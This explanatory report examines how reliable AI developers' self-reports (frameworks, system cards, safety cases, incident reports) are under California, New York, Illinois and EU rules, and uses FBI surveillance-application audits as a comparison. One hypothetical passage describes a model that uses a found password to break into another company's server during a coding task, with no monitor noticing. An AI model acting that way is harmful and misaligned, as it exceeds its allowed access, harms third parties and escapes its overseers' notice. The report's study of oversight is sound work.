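# How reliable is developer self-reporting as the basis for AI safety oversight?

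## What developers report about safety, and why surveillance applications are a useful comparison

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish or file accounts of the dangers their models pose and the precautions they take. Regulators, customers and outside researchers depend on these accounts because the test results, logs and internal decisions behind them stay inside the company. A self-report is any statement about safety or compliance that comes from the organisation under oversight. Self-reporting is much older than AI. Factories report their own emissions, and police agencies write their own warrant applications. In some of those fields, auditors have later checked the files and counted the mistakes, which gives a rough idea of how accurate self-reports are likely to be when the overseer cannot check them.

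### The four documents

Overseers of AI rely mainly on four kinds of document, all written by the developer. A safety framework sets out how the developer will assess severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels, such as which safeguards it will add once a model can really help someone build a biological weapon. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that the company runs only in-house. The law addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. A framework consists mostly of promises, so little in it can be judged true or false when it is published. Overseers have more to check once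 the developer states that it has kept those promises.

Most of the checkable facts are in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It lists the evaluations the company ran, the version of the model each was run on, and the scores. The law requires less. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, along with the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

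A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts these into types suited to AI. A developer might claim that its model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a pathogen, and offer low test scores as evidence. The developer then has to explain why low scores on those tests mean low risk in the world. A safety case can therefore fail even when all its facts are correct, if the inference from them does not hold. This danger is greater for AI than for reactors or aircraft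 because, as *A Structured Approach* points out, the older practice relied on well-specified system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes.

In an incident report, a developer tells an authority or the public about a harmful or unintended event involving a model. The required detail depends heavily on the rules. California's reporting form must cover four items: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether in-house use was involved. Companies that have signed the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must provide nine, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but its Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, will publish anonymised and aggregated information each year, starting in 2027.

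| Document | Main readers | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public and regulators | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| System card | Public, customers, researchers | Voluntary as such, but developers must publish a "transparency report", and a system card can serve as one | Signatories must send the AI Office a "Model Report" on similar matters, and publish a summary where necessary |
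| Safety case | The developer's own decision-makers, sometimes regulators | Voluntary | The closest thing is a section of the Model Report that justifies why the risks are acceptable |
| Incident report | Regulators, mostly in confidence | Developers must report critical safety incidents | Signatories must report serious incidents |

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows in January 2027, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* phases in over 2027 and 2028. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to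 Regulate Frontier AI*. In Europe the binding law is the AI Act. The code is an optional way of showing compliance with it, though according to the European Commission most of the relevant companies have signed, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. There is no broad federal duty in the United States to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

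### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach, a phrase taken from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law. AI changes so fast that early, detailed rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The state therefore trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

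This arrangement is much further along in trusting developers than in verifying what they report. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, which left time for an auditing industry to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. Late amendments, summarised in another analysis by the Assembly committee, also took the risk assessments of in-house models out of public view, so the state receives only a confidential summary. The remaining means of verification are mostly indirect: whistleblower protections, a channel for the public to report incidents, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban can deter only developers that expect to be found out. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California will need to strengthen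 its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

The EU's AI Office receives somewhat more evidence. Each Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to see how a test worked, but they are weak evidence that a reported score is accurate. If a developer had mis-scored a tenth of the transcripts in an evaluation, five random samples would include at least one of them only about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and the overseer would still have to recognise the error.

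### How the surveillance court works

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, established under a 1978 statute, decides whether the FBI may secretly wiretap or search people it suspects of working for a foreign power, including as spies or terrorists. An FBI agent assembles the facts, a Justice Department lawyer drafts the application, officials at several levels approve it, and a federal officer swears to it. The judge then decides whether the application shows probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order against a US person lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

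Only the government takes part in a surveillance application. The target does not know about it, so nobody involved has both a reason to dispute the facts and the knowledge to do so. Judges also grant ordinary search warrants after hearing one side, but a defendant may be able to challenge such a warrant later. Surveillance orders have generally not faced such challenges, and the records are secret. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2021) explains in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* that the court therefore relies on the government's declaration that the facts are sound. A judge with doubts can send questions back, but the Justice Department lawyer works out the answers with the same FBI agent who supplied the facts.

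A regulator reading a system card is in a similar position to a judge reviewing a surveillance application. The developer ran the tests, holds the logs and chose what to describe. It often has good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how a model's safeguards fail would help attackers. No opposing party with equal access can challenge its account. The comparison is far from perfect. System cards are not sworn under oath, and the state laws let a developer release a model without asking permission. Developers also have a product to sell, unlike FBI agents. Some of these differences make the lessons from surveillance applications more relevant to AI, and others make them less so.

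The court's record is useful mainly because the Inspector General eventually compared a sample of 29 applications with the FBI's supporting files. The government then told the court of 209 errors, four of which it judged material.

### Four ways a report can fail

Suppose a developer releases a new model and states in the system card that it ran its biological-weapons tests on the released version, when it had tested a version from six weeks earlier. Anyone with access to the test logs could show that the statement is false.

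The company also writes that outside experts spent 300 hours trying to break the model's safeguards. An auditor asks for timesheets or invoices, and nobody can find any. The statement is unsupported, meaning there is no adequate record for it, though the experts may well have put in the hours.

Every score in the chapter on cyberattacks is right, but the company left out a second run with better tools, in which the model solved twice as many tasks. This is an omission, meaning that the reporting party knew a relevant fact and did not include it. A reviewer who only compares each sentence with its supporting document would pass the chapter. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to search the underlying records for what is missing from the card and know enough about such tests to see that the second run mattered.

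Some months later, while working on an in-house coding task, the model uses a password it has found to enter another company's server. No monitor raises an alarm, and the logs expire after 30 days. The developer files no incident report because it sincerely believes it has nothing to report. Reviewing the developer's documents would be of little use, because none of them records the event. Better monitoring or a complaint from the server's owner might have revealed it. A recital in the EU code warns that information about the lead-up to an incident may already be lost or overwritten when a company learns of it, and calls for record-keeping before anything goes wrong.

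None of this shows whether anyone lied. The false statement about the tested version could come from an engineer who copied a paragraph from an old draft, or from a manager who knew that the newer version had scored worse. The overseer is equally misinformed in both cases, but the remedies differ. A second reader and a good filing system will catch many copying mistakes, but they do much less against a person who intends to deceive, since that person can alter the files too. SB 53 partly reflects this distinction by exempting false statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but careless developer could therefore still break the law.

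Errors can also come from bias, which falls between an innocent slip and a lie. The Inspector General lists confirmation bias among the risks of having FBI agents gather the support for their own applications. Similarly, a safety team that hopes to release on schedule could stop looking for stronger attacks after the first reassuring result. Its errors would then tend to make the model look safer than it is, even though nobody lied. Innocent slips should favour and hurt the author about equally often, so a set of errors that nearly all favour the author suggests bias or deceit, though it doesn't show which. Ruling out deceit takes far more access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out materially significant deception. They judge that the top two levels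 are not yet feasible.

### Why an error count needs a denominator

If a critic finds ten errors in a system card, the error rate is 5 per cent if the card has 200 checkable statements, but half a per cent if it has 2,000. A critic who checks only the suspicious passages will find a higher rate than the whole document contains. To get a usable error rate, the checker has to decide beforehand what counts as a statement and as an error, check the whole document or a random sample of it, and divide the number of errors by the number of statements checked. Because a wrong date and a wrong risk level count equally in this rate, auditors also count material errors, which are misstatements or omissions that could have influenced the overseer's decision.

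Omissions are hard to measure this way because nobody can list every relevant fact a document might have contained. An auditor can count omissions per document but can't easily give a percentage. A percentage is even harder to calculate for incident reports, because it would require knowing how many incidents happened, including those no one noticed. A developer that improves its monitoring may report twice as many incidents even if its models behave the same as before, and it will then look less safe than a competitor that monitors poorly.

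Nobody appears to have published a line-by-line audit of an AI developer's safety documents that reports how many statements were checked and how many failed, and an outsider would find it very hard to do one. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly accessible products. Outsiders can rarely tell from such material exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. From 2028, the Illinois audits should give auditors access to unredacted material. The auditors' reports must, among other things, judge whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. An auditor could meet these requirements without counting statements.

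Judging how reliable these documents are requires combining different kinds of evidence: audits in other fields, experiments on self-reporting, and cases in which outsiders have been able to check an AI developer's claims. The surveillance applications deserve the most attention because, since 2001, the FBI's own rules have required a supporting document on file for every factual statement. An auditor can therefore check an application against its file line by line.

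## Error rates found when auditors checked sworn surveillance applications

### The 75 applications of 2000

In September 2000 the Department of Justice admitted to the surveillance court that some 75 sworn applications, all related to major terrorist attacks on the United States, contained material misstatements and omissions (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2002).

Nearly all the errors involved "the wall", a set of rules that limited how much criminal investigators could see of intelligence wiretaps. The FBI can get an intelligence surveillance order on easier terms than a criminal wiretap, and the court did not want prosecutors to use these orders to avoid the stricter requirements. Some agents misdescribed how far the FBI kept its intelligence and criminal investigators apart. The FBI Director wrongly certified that a target was not under criminal investigation. Other agents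 left out a target's earlier relationship with the FBI, or a federal prosecutor's interview with a target.

The court called a special meeting that November. It decided to refuse inaccurate affidavits from FBI agents, whether or not the agents had meant to deceive, and it barred one agent from swearing to applications. In March 2001 the government reported another series of misstatements. Agents had described a wall between two squads, but everyone was on the same squad, and one supervisor oversaw both investigations and did all the screening. The FBI introduced the Woods file the next month.

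The court did not record how many applications the department had checked to find the 75, so these discoveries don't give an error rate. They show that the judges could detect little by reading the applications. The court learned of the errors from the government's own notices, and some errors went uncorrected for more than a year even though the government already had procedures for verifying its applications. In May 2002, after more than a year of internal investigation, the court still had no explanation of how the errors had happened.

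### The Carter Page applications

In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported 17 significant errors and omissions across the application and three renewals the FBI used to surveil Carter Page, who was affiliated with Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The surveillance lasted 11 months, from October 2016 to September 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, a summary of the court case that followed.

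One error concerned Christopher Steele, an outside source whose reports the FBI used in the applications. The FBI gave the court the impression that prosecutors had found Steele's earlier information reliable enough to use in court, and that the FBI had corroborated more of it than it had. FBI rules required the agent who handled Steele to approve this description, but nobody obtained his approval, and he later told the Inspector General that he would have refused it.

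The FBI also interviewed the person who had supplied much of Steele's information. This person contradicted Steele's reports on several critical points, but the FBI kept relying on the reports in its renewal applications. An accuracy review could easily have missed this failure, because Steele's reports would still have supported the sentences that agents drew from them. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to read the interviews as well. The missing approval was easier to catch because it left a visible gap in the Woods file.

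The Justice Department later accepted that the evidence in at least two of the four applications had been too weak to establish probable cause. That made the Page case far more serious than a set of clerical slips, but it was a single, politically explosive investigation and couldn't show how accurate the FBI's other applications were.

### How the Inspector General audited 29 applications

The Inspector General started an audit the same month to find out. Auditors visited eight FBI field offices of different sizes and chose 29 applications from the more than 700 that those offices had submitted on US persons between October 2014 and September 2019. The entire FBI had 3,399 such applications in that period. The sample had roughly the FBI's usual mix of counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases, and the surveillance had ended in all of them.

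The auditors tried to trace every statement of fact in an application to a document in its Woods file. They noted a problem if the document contradicted the statement or did not clearly support it, or if the file contained nothing about it. They then discussed the problems with the case agent or a supervisor, when one was available, and resolved some of them.

The auditors did not look beyond the Woods file, so they could not tell whether an unsupported statement was true, or whether other case records contradicted a supported one. They did not set out to find omissions or judge whether any error was material. They used a judgmental sample, choosing applications to cover a wide range of cases rather than drawing them at random, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General warns that the results cannot be generalized to the FBI's other applications. The auditors had also planned an in-depth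 study of renewals, but the pandemic stopped it.

### From about 500 issues to 209 errors

Inspector General Michael Horowitz reported the first results in March 2020 in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the 29 applications, and in three of those cases it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and a range from fewer than five to about 65.

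Horowitz called these problems "issues", and only about a third of them turned out to be errors. Others soon described the issues as errors. For instance, the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) overstates the finding by giving an average of 20 errors per application.

In April 2020, the surveillance court ordered the government to assess all 29 applications. FBI lawyers in the eight field offices reviewed each one again, and this time they could search the case file and other FBI records for support. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division then decided which issues were errors and which errors were material. They reported to the court in June, July and October.

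The Inspector General's rounded average of 20 issues in each of 25 applications implies a total of about 500. The department included 162 of these among the errors it reported. In 209 other instances, the FBI found adequate support elsewhere in its records, so the statement could stand, although the agent had broken the rule that the support must be in the Woods file. The department's lawyers dismissed about 150 more (a count based on their notes on each application) because the agents had described the documents correctly. The three groups add up to about 520, close to the total implied by the average.

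The FBI's lawyers also found 47 errors that the auditors had not raised, at least 15 of them in applications whose Woods files the auditors never saw. This brought the total to 209 errors, coincidentally the same as the number of gaps in the files.

The total of 209 errors is therefore partly a self-report. The government counted the errors under a court order, working largely from a list that outsiders had drawn up. That list seems to have made a difference. In 30 instances, FBI field staff insisted that an issue was not an error, and the department's lawyers overruled them. One field office dismissed an omission as "subjective" and irrelevant to probable cause, but the lawyers later classed it as material.

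The department found no inaccurate statements in two of the 29 applications, but neither complied with the FBI's own procedure. One had no Woods file, and the other's file lacked proper support for some statements.

### What the errors were

The four material errors were in three applications, each on a different target:

- An agent reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.
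- An agent wrote that the target had become sympathetic to a particular terrorist group. The witness had spoken only of sympathy for radical causes.
- An agent gave a date on which the target was using a financial account. Some of the evidence for this was several years older than the date, and it was unclear how recently the government had confirmed the use.
- An agent left out the required statement on the reliability of one of two confidential sources.

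Two of the four are omissions, though the auditors were not looking for any. The context missing from the account of the provocative remarks was in the supporting documents, so someone comparing those documents with the application could notice it. Facts held elsewhere in the FBI's records would not show up this way, so the count of 209 probably includes only a small part of what agents left out.

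The first three errors all made the evidence against the target look stronger or more recent than it was. This could be a sign of bias, but three errors are far too few to show it. Outsiders can't tell which side the other errors favoured because the public versions of the department's filings are too heavily redacted.

The department judged the remaining 205 errors non-material and divided them into five types.

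| Type | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from the source document | 93 | 45% | The agent wrote that the target was returning from the country of counterintelligence concern. The record named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | 20% | The agent dated a review of records to November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typographical error | 38 | 19% | The agent quoted "will be ready" where the document had "I'll be ready" |
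| Unsupported statement | 17 | 8% | The agent wrote that a source had heard something from the target's family. The record showed only that the source had reported it |
| Wrong source named | 15 | 7% | The agent credited a search of public social media with information that came from a human source |

The department's lawyers normally write "on or about" before a date in an application, which allows some leeway, but for this exercise they counted any date that differed from the record as an error. Even so, 125 of the 205 errors were neither wrong dates nor typing mistakes.

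Unsupported statements make up only 8 per cent of the table because the FBI could search all its records before the department finalised the count. An auditor with access only to the Woods files would have counted many more.

### How 3 per cent of statements becomes 93 per cent of applications

The FBI's lawyers counted factual statements as well as errors, so it is possible to calculate an error rate, which most counts of errors don't allow. The Department of Justice's *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020), filed in June, covered 14 applications with about 2,651 statements. The lawyers flagged 64 errors, or 2.4 per cent. In July the department filed a second response under the same title on the other 15 applications, which had 139 errors in about 4,120 statements, or 3.4 per cent. The department reported six more errors in October, bringing the total to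 209 errors in about 6,771 statements, or 3.1 per cent.

About 97 per cent of the statements in the FBI's applications held up, but 27 of the 29 applications, or 93 per cent, contained errors. The figures are compatible because the applications are long and a single mistake is enough to count an application as containing errors. The FBI's defenders and critics could therefore each cite an accurate figure.

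In the first batch an application had about 189 statements on average (2,651 ÷ 14). Suppose that each statement had a 2.4 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of all the others. The chance that a whole application was free of errors would then be 0.976 multiplied by itself 189 times:

0.976¹⁸⁹ ≈ 0.01

Only about 1 per cent of applications would be free of errors. For half of them to be error-free, the error rate would have to fall to about one statement in 270, or 0.4 per cent. Finding an error in nearly every long document is weak evidence of carelessness, because we should expect the same even from fairly careful authors.

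The assumption of independence isn't quite true. If it were, the chance of finding even one error-free application among the 29 would be only about one in eight, and there were two. In the June and July filings, the number of errors per application ranged from zero to 23. Four applications accounted for 78 of the 203 errors, while more than half of the applications had six or fewer.

Some of the errors in the first batch came from copying. The batch included several applications on the same person, and agents had reused old text without checking it again. One misdescription of a source document and one typing mistake each appeared in four applications, so they were counted as eight errors. The department found about nine such repeats in the batch. The second batch had no renewals on the same person, so copying can't explain its higher error rate. Perhaps some agents or offices were more careful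 than others, or some cases were more complicated, but an outsider can't tell from the redacted filings.

Because the errors cluster, the average is a poor guide to any single application. A judge reviewing one application may care most about the chance that it contains a material error. In the sample, 3 of the 29 applications did, or about 10 per cent. If the auditors had drawn the sample at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be 2 to 27 per cent. The sample wasn't random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

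| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with any error | 27 of 29 | 93% |
| Applications with a material error | 3 of 29 | 10% |
| Errors and gaps in the files, per statement | 418 of about 6,771 | 6.2% |
| Errors | 209 of about 6,771 | 3.1% |
| Errors, leaving out typing mistakes | 171 of about 6,771 | 2.5% |
| Errors, leaving out typing mistakes and non-material date errors | 129 of about 6,771 | 1.9% |
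| Material errors | 4 of about 6,771 | 0.06% |

The error rates per statement are approximate because the number of statements depends on how the FBI's lawyers split up sentences. Splitting them more finely would have produced a lower error rate from the same text. Omissions also count as errors, even though they don't belong to any statement. Still, only a very different way of counting would move the overall rate far outside the range of 2 to 6 per cent.

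### How many files were missing

After the first results came out, the FBI made an inventory of the Woods files for all of its more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General worked out from the field offices' paperwork that at least 183 files had been missing or incomplete, including the four its auditors already knew about. That is about 2.6 per cent, compared with 14 per cent (4 of 29) in the audit sample.

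If 2.6 per cent were the true rate everywhere, a random sample of 29 would include four or more missing files less than 1 per cent of the time. But the inventory covered every field office and every kind of target, including people who were not US persons, while the auditors looked only at applications on US persons from eight offices. Two of their four missing files also seem to belong to a single group of related applications, so one lapse may have counted twice.

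The two figures also come from different observers. The auditors checked whether the FBI could produce each file they asked for, whereas in the inventory each field office reported on its own files. The offices' paperwork varied so much that the Inspector General treats 183 as a minimum. The true share was probably somewhat above 2.6 per cent, but there is little reason to think it was as high as 14 per cent.

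The surveillance court learned even less from the inventory. In July 2020 the FBI told the court that it had "located or remediated" over 99 per cent of the files, and in November the Justice Department reported that the FBI had accounted for all of them. An FBI official told the Inspector General that if an office found a file incomplete and rebuilt it before the deadline, the department would describe that file to the court as accounted for. The reports were accurate, but none gave the number of files that offices had needed to repair, so the judges could not work out the state of the files, which they had asked about.

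### The dispute over which errors matter

The court had asked the government which errors were material and whether any had invalidated a surveillance order. These questions differ because an error that could have influenced the judges may not have changed the result. Justice Department lawyers wrote that, when deciding what is material, they lean towards disclosing whatever the judges would want to know.

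The department accepted, for example, that the error in the statement about the terrorist group was material, because the government had to show that the target was an agent of that group. But it argued that the application contained enough other recent evidence to justify the order. It concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined an authorisation. The FBI's acting general counsel told the court that this result should "instill confidence" in how the FBI used its powers.

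The FBI gave the public a similar message in a press statement of 30 July 2020. It stressed that the reviewers had found "only two material errors" in thousands of facts, and said the rest included minor typing mistakes and slightly wrong dates. It did not mention that 124 of the 201 non-material errors known by then were of other kinds. The department reported the other two material errors three months later.

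The Inspector General objected to the tolerance for error that these statements conveyed, but took no position on whether the orders were valid and acknowledged that the court's own question had put the focus on materiality. FBI policy requires applications to be "scrupulously accurate", with no exception for facts that turn out not to matter. Frequent small errors also suggest that nobody is checking properly, and an agency that doesn't check will eventually get something important wrong. The Inspector General pointed to the Page applications as a case where this had happened.

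Some people at the FBI thought the auditors had the wrong priorities. One field office complained that its agents were putting their effort into "picture perfect Woods binders" instead of getting the material facts right. This complaint has some merit, because agents have limited time and a trivial fact takes as long to document as an important one.

The evidence on whether small errors predict large ones is thin and mixed. In the first batch, the application with the material omission also had the most non-material errors, 15. In the second, the application with the material misstatement had nine other errors, almost exactly the average. The Page applications fit the Inspector General's argument poorly. emptywheel's *Cross Filings NSD Figures Out How Woods Procedures Are Supposed to Work* (2020), a post on a national security blog, notes that they had fewer violations of the Woods file rules,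 on average, than the 29 applications in the audit. An auditor who ranked applications by gaps in the Woods file would not have put Page's near the top, although no other application discussed here is known to have had such serious defects.

The Inspector General has a stronger argument about who judges whether an error is material. In the audit sample, the department that had submitted the applications made that judgement about its own errors. Before the audit, errors often did not even reach that stage. The FBI and the department had been running their own accuracy reviews for years, and Horowitz looked at 34 of their reports, covering 42 applications. The reviewers had found about 390 issues in 39 of those applications, and nobody had classed any of them as material.

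None of the 390 issues was reported as material, but at the rates in the audit sample, one would expect roughly four to seven material errors, depending on whether the issues were more like the 209 errors or the full 418 failures. The comparison is rough, because only one application was in both groups and the reports sorted issues differently. The finding is also doubtful because about 250 of the issues came from the FBI's own reviews, and the FBI had to pass on only the errors it thought might be material. Most of the 390 issues were therefore counted as not material because the FBI saw no reason to ask the department's lawyers, who were supposed to decide. The lawyers told the auditors that the FBI had never asked them to do so and had not formally sent them the results.

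These internal reviews were also less strict than the audit. Field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check and could collect missing documents before the review began. Even so, the reviewers found an average of nine issues per application.

### A scale with four grades

In *Chairman's White Paper*, Adam Klein (2021) proposed a way to make such counts more informative. Klein wrote the paper as chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, but the views in it are Klein's own. The board had obtained the 19 counterterrorism applications from the Inspector General's sample and the Justice Department's detailed replies on the alleged errors, but it did not see the underlying evidence.

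Klein thought that the figures from both sides could mislead. A raw total makes the record look worse than it is, because a misspelt word counts as much as a false accusation. The label "non-material" has the opposite effect, since it puts errors about important facts in the same category as misspelt words. Klein suggested four grades instead:

1. Misstatements of facts that helped to establish probable cause, such as how often the target had spoken to a suspected terrorist.
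2. Omissions of known facts that would have weakened the case for probable cause.
3. Misstatements of side facts, such as the name of the target's high school.
4. Trivial typing mistakes.

Klein would worry most about errors of the first two grades. Errors of the third grade suggest sloppiness and make other errors more likely. Klein thinks typing mistakes should be left out of the totals, though a large number of them can be a sign of other problems.

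Klein's test differs from the department's mainly in that it grades an error only by the fact's role in the application, while the department also considers how strong the case was without that fact. If an agent reports twice the actual number of phone calls between a target and a known terrorist, the department could call the error non-material because the rest of the evidence was overwhelming. Klein would still put it in the first grade. Klein's approach seems better for measuring how carefully agents write. Under the department's test, the number of material errors depends on the strength of the cases as well as the accuracy of the applications, so an agency could lower it just by taking on stronger cases.

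Grading an error requires knowledge of the case, however. A wrong date matters little if it only records when the FBI opened a file on a source, but it could be central if it helps show when a target began planning an attack. Klein also warns against treating small departures from a source document as harmless, because a detail such as the number of a target's foreign trips is likely to bear on probable cause.

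By this standard, at least one of the errors the department gave as examples of non-material ones looks more serious than that. The agent who named the wrong country wrongly placed a suspected foreign agent in the country that the FBI was worried about. That error plausibly belongs in the first grade. The 38 typing mistakes clearly belong in the fourth. Klein did not publish a count by grade. Sorting the other non-material errors would take someone who could read the unredacted filings and judge what each fact contributed to the case.

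## What the verification file and later reforms changed

### The Woods procedure, step by step

The errors in the 29 applications got past a procedure that the FBI had designed to catch them. The Woods procedure covers the facts behind probable cause, any criminal investigation of the target, and any relationship between the target and the FBI, for instance as an informant. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes how it worked in the years the auditors examined:

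1. The case agent, who runs the investigation, fills in a request form. A Justice Department lawyer uses it to draft the application.
2. The agent finds a document to support every factual statement and puts it in the Woods file. FBI policy asks for the most authoritative document that exists. The agent also searches FBI databases for criminal cases against the target and for past dealings with the FBI.
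3. If the application relies on a confidential source, the agent asks the source's handler to confirm the description of the source's reliability.
4. When the wording is final, the agent checks it against the file and signs a form.
5. The agent's supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form, affirming that every statement has support.
6. A programme manager at FBI headquarters verifies any facts that only headquarters can check, such as those in tightly restricted records. Until July 2021, this manager usually also swore to the application as a whole.

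For a renewal, the agent has to verify every old statement again, along with the new ones. The several renewals Klein read seemed to consist of the original text with new material inserted in bold. This layout may encourage agents to rely on the old facts instead of asking whether the case is still sound.

The U.S. government's *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020) shows that the FBI did not require agents to keep a separate file of supporting documents until February 2006. The Inspector General dates the whole procedure, including the file, to April 2001, when the FBI told agents and headquarters supervisors to review each application for accuracy. All 29 applications in the audit came after February 2006, so the file requirement applied to every one of them.

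Three people signed each application. If each of them independently caught half of the errors, only one error in eight would reach the judge (0.5³ = 0.125). But the headquarters manager typically had no detailed knowledge of the case and relied on the field office's signatures. If the later reviewers simply trusted the first one, half of the errors would reach the judge despite the three signatures.

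### How errors got through

An auditor can test the agent's work by comparing the application with the documents in the file, but the supervisor's review left almost no record. FBI policy required supervisors to certify that they had reviewed the file but didn't specify how to do or record the review. The auditors generally found only a signature, with no comments to the agent or marks showing that someone had traced a statement to its source. They therefore couldn't tell whether supervisors had checked the files badly or hadn't checked them at all. Given more than 400 failures in 29 applications, both probably happened.

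Supervisors were also close to the investigations. Someone who knows the case can check a file quickly, but a supervisor who already believes that the target met a foreign spy in March may accept that claim without looking for the supporting document. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the file before the application went to court.

Many files could not be properly checked later. FBI policy required agents to create a Woods file but did not specify where to keep it or for how long. Some agents made a tidy binder for each application, while others kept a stack of papers. Some used a single file for an application and all its renewals, which they called "cannibalizing" the file. If a renewal dropped a statement, the agent might remove the supporting document, so the file no longer supported the earlier application, which a judge had already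 approved. Other files were probably lost when an agent moved to another office or destroyed after the case closed.

When the FBI told the court in 2020 that it had accounted for all its verification files, the total included an unstated number that field offices had only just rebuilt. A rebuilt file is weaker evidence than an original because it shows only that the FBI can find support for a statement now. The purpose of the procedure was to have the agent look at that support before anyone swore to the statement.

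Reviews after an application reached the court were too few to make up for this. Lawyers in each FBI field office reviewed one or two active applications every six months, and the Justice Department's National Security Division visited 25 to 30 offices a year. According to Klein, the division reviewed 395 applications between 2015 and 2018, when the court was approving more than a thousand a year. An application therefore had less than a one in ten chance of being reviewed by someone outside the FBI.

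Advance notice weakened these reviews further because they measured how well an office could prepare a file, whereas the judge had relied on the file as it stood when the application was made. FBI policy recommended that supervisors recheck the file before a review. The reviewers still found plenty of errors, so the supervisors had either skipped this step or done it poorly.

The FBI also learned little from the results. The National Security Division summarised them in "trends reports", but it issued none for 2015, and its report on 2016 and 2017 came out in November 2019. An agent who misunderstood the rules in January 2016 could have repeated the mistake for almost four years before the report appeared. The reports sorted errors by type without explaining why agents made them. The division did not follow up on its recommendations, because it had no authority to order the FBI to act on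 them.

The auditors looked at 22 completed reviews by FBI field office lawyers and often could not tell whether anyone had corrected the errors. The national security lawyers at headquarters received the results of both kinds of review but did not search them for patterns. Nobody at the FBI was responsible for whether the procedure as a whole worked.

### Why a support file cannot reveal omissions

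Even a perfect Woods file would have done little to reveal facts that an agent left out of the application. A reviewer who works from the application's sentences has nothing to check when a fact is missing. The agent also chooses what goes into the file, so the document that records the fact probably isn't there either.

In January 2020, the U.S. government conceded to the court that its accuracy reviews would not uncover relevant information that was missing from the file and that nobody had passed on to the Justice Department's lawyers. It added that many of the most serious problems in the Carter Page applications were omissions of this kind.

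The first Page application shows how large the gap can be. The Inspector General listed seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in it, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, and five are mainly omissions. For example, the FBI left out that another US agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and that Page had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. Agents also quoted remarks by Page that fitted their theory and left out his denials. The other two problems were easier to find from the Woods file. It lacked the handler's approval for the description of Christopher Steele's record, and it contained a document that contradicted a claim about whom Steele had shared his research with.

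A support file is also only as reliable as the documents in it. During the Page investigation, an FBI lawyer altered an e-mail from the other agency to state wrongly that Page had not been a source for that agency. If an agent had put that claim in an application and the altered e-mail in the file, an accuracy review would have found that the two matched. A reviewer could have discovered the change only by getting the original from the agency that sent it.

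### The court's orders and the Kris brief

Most of the reforms came from outside the FBI. In December 2019, after the Inspector General's report on Page, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the surveillance court ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications accurate and complete. FBI Director Christopher Wray replied with 12 corrective actions, most of which changed forms, added checklists or introduced training.

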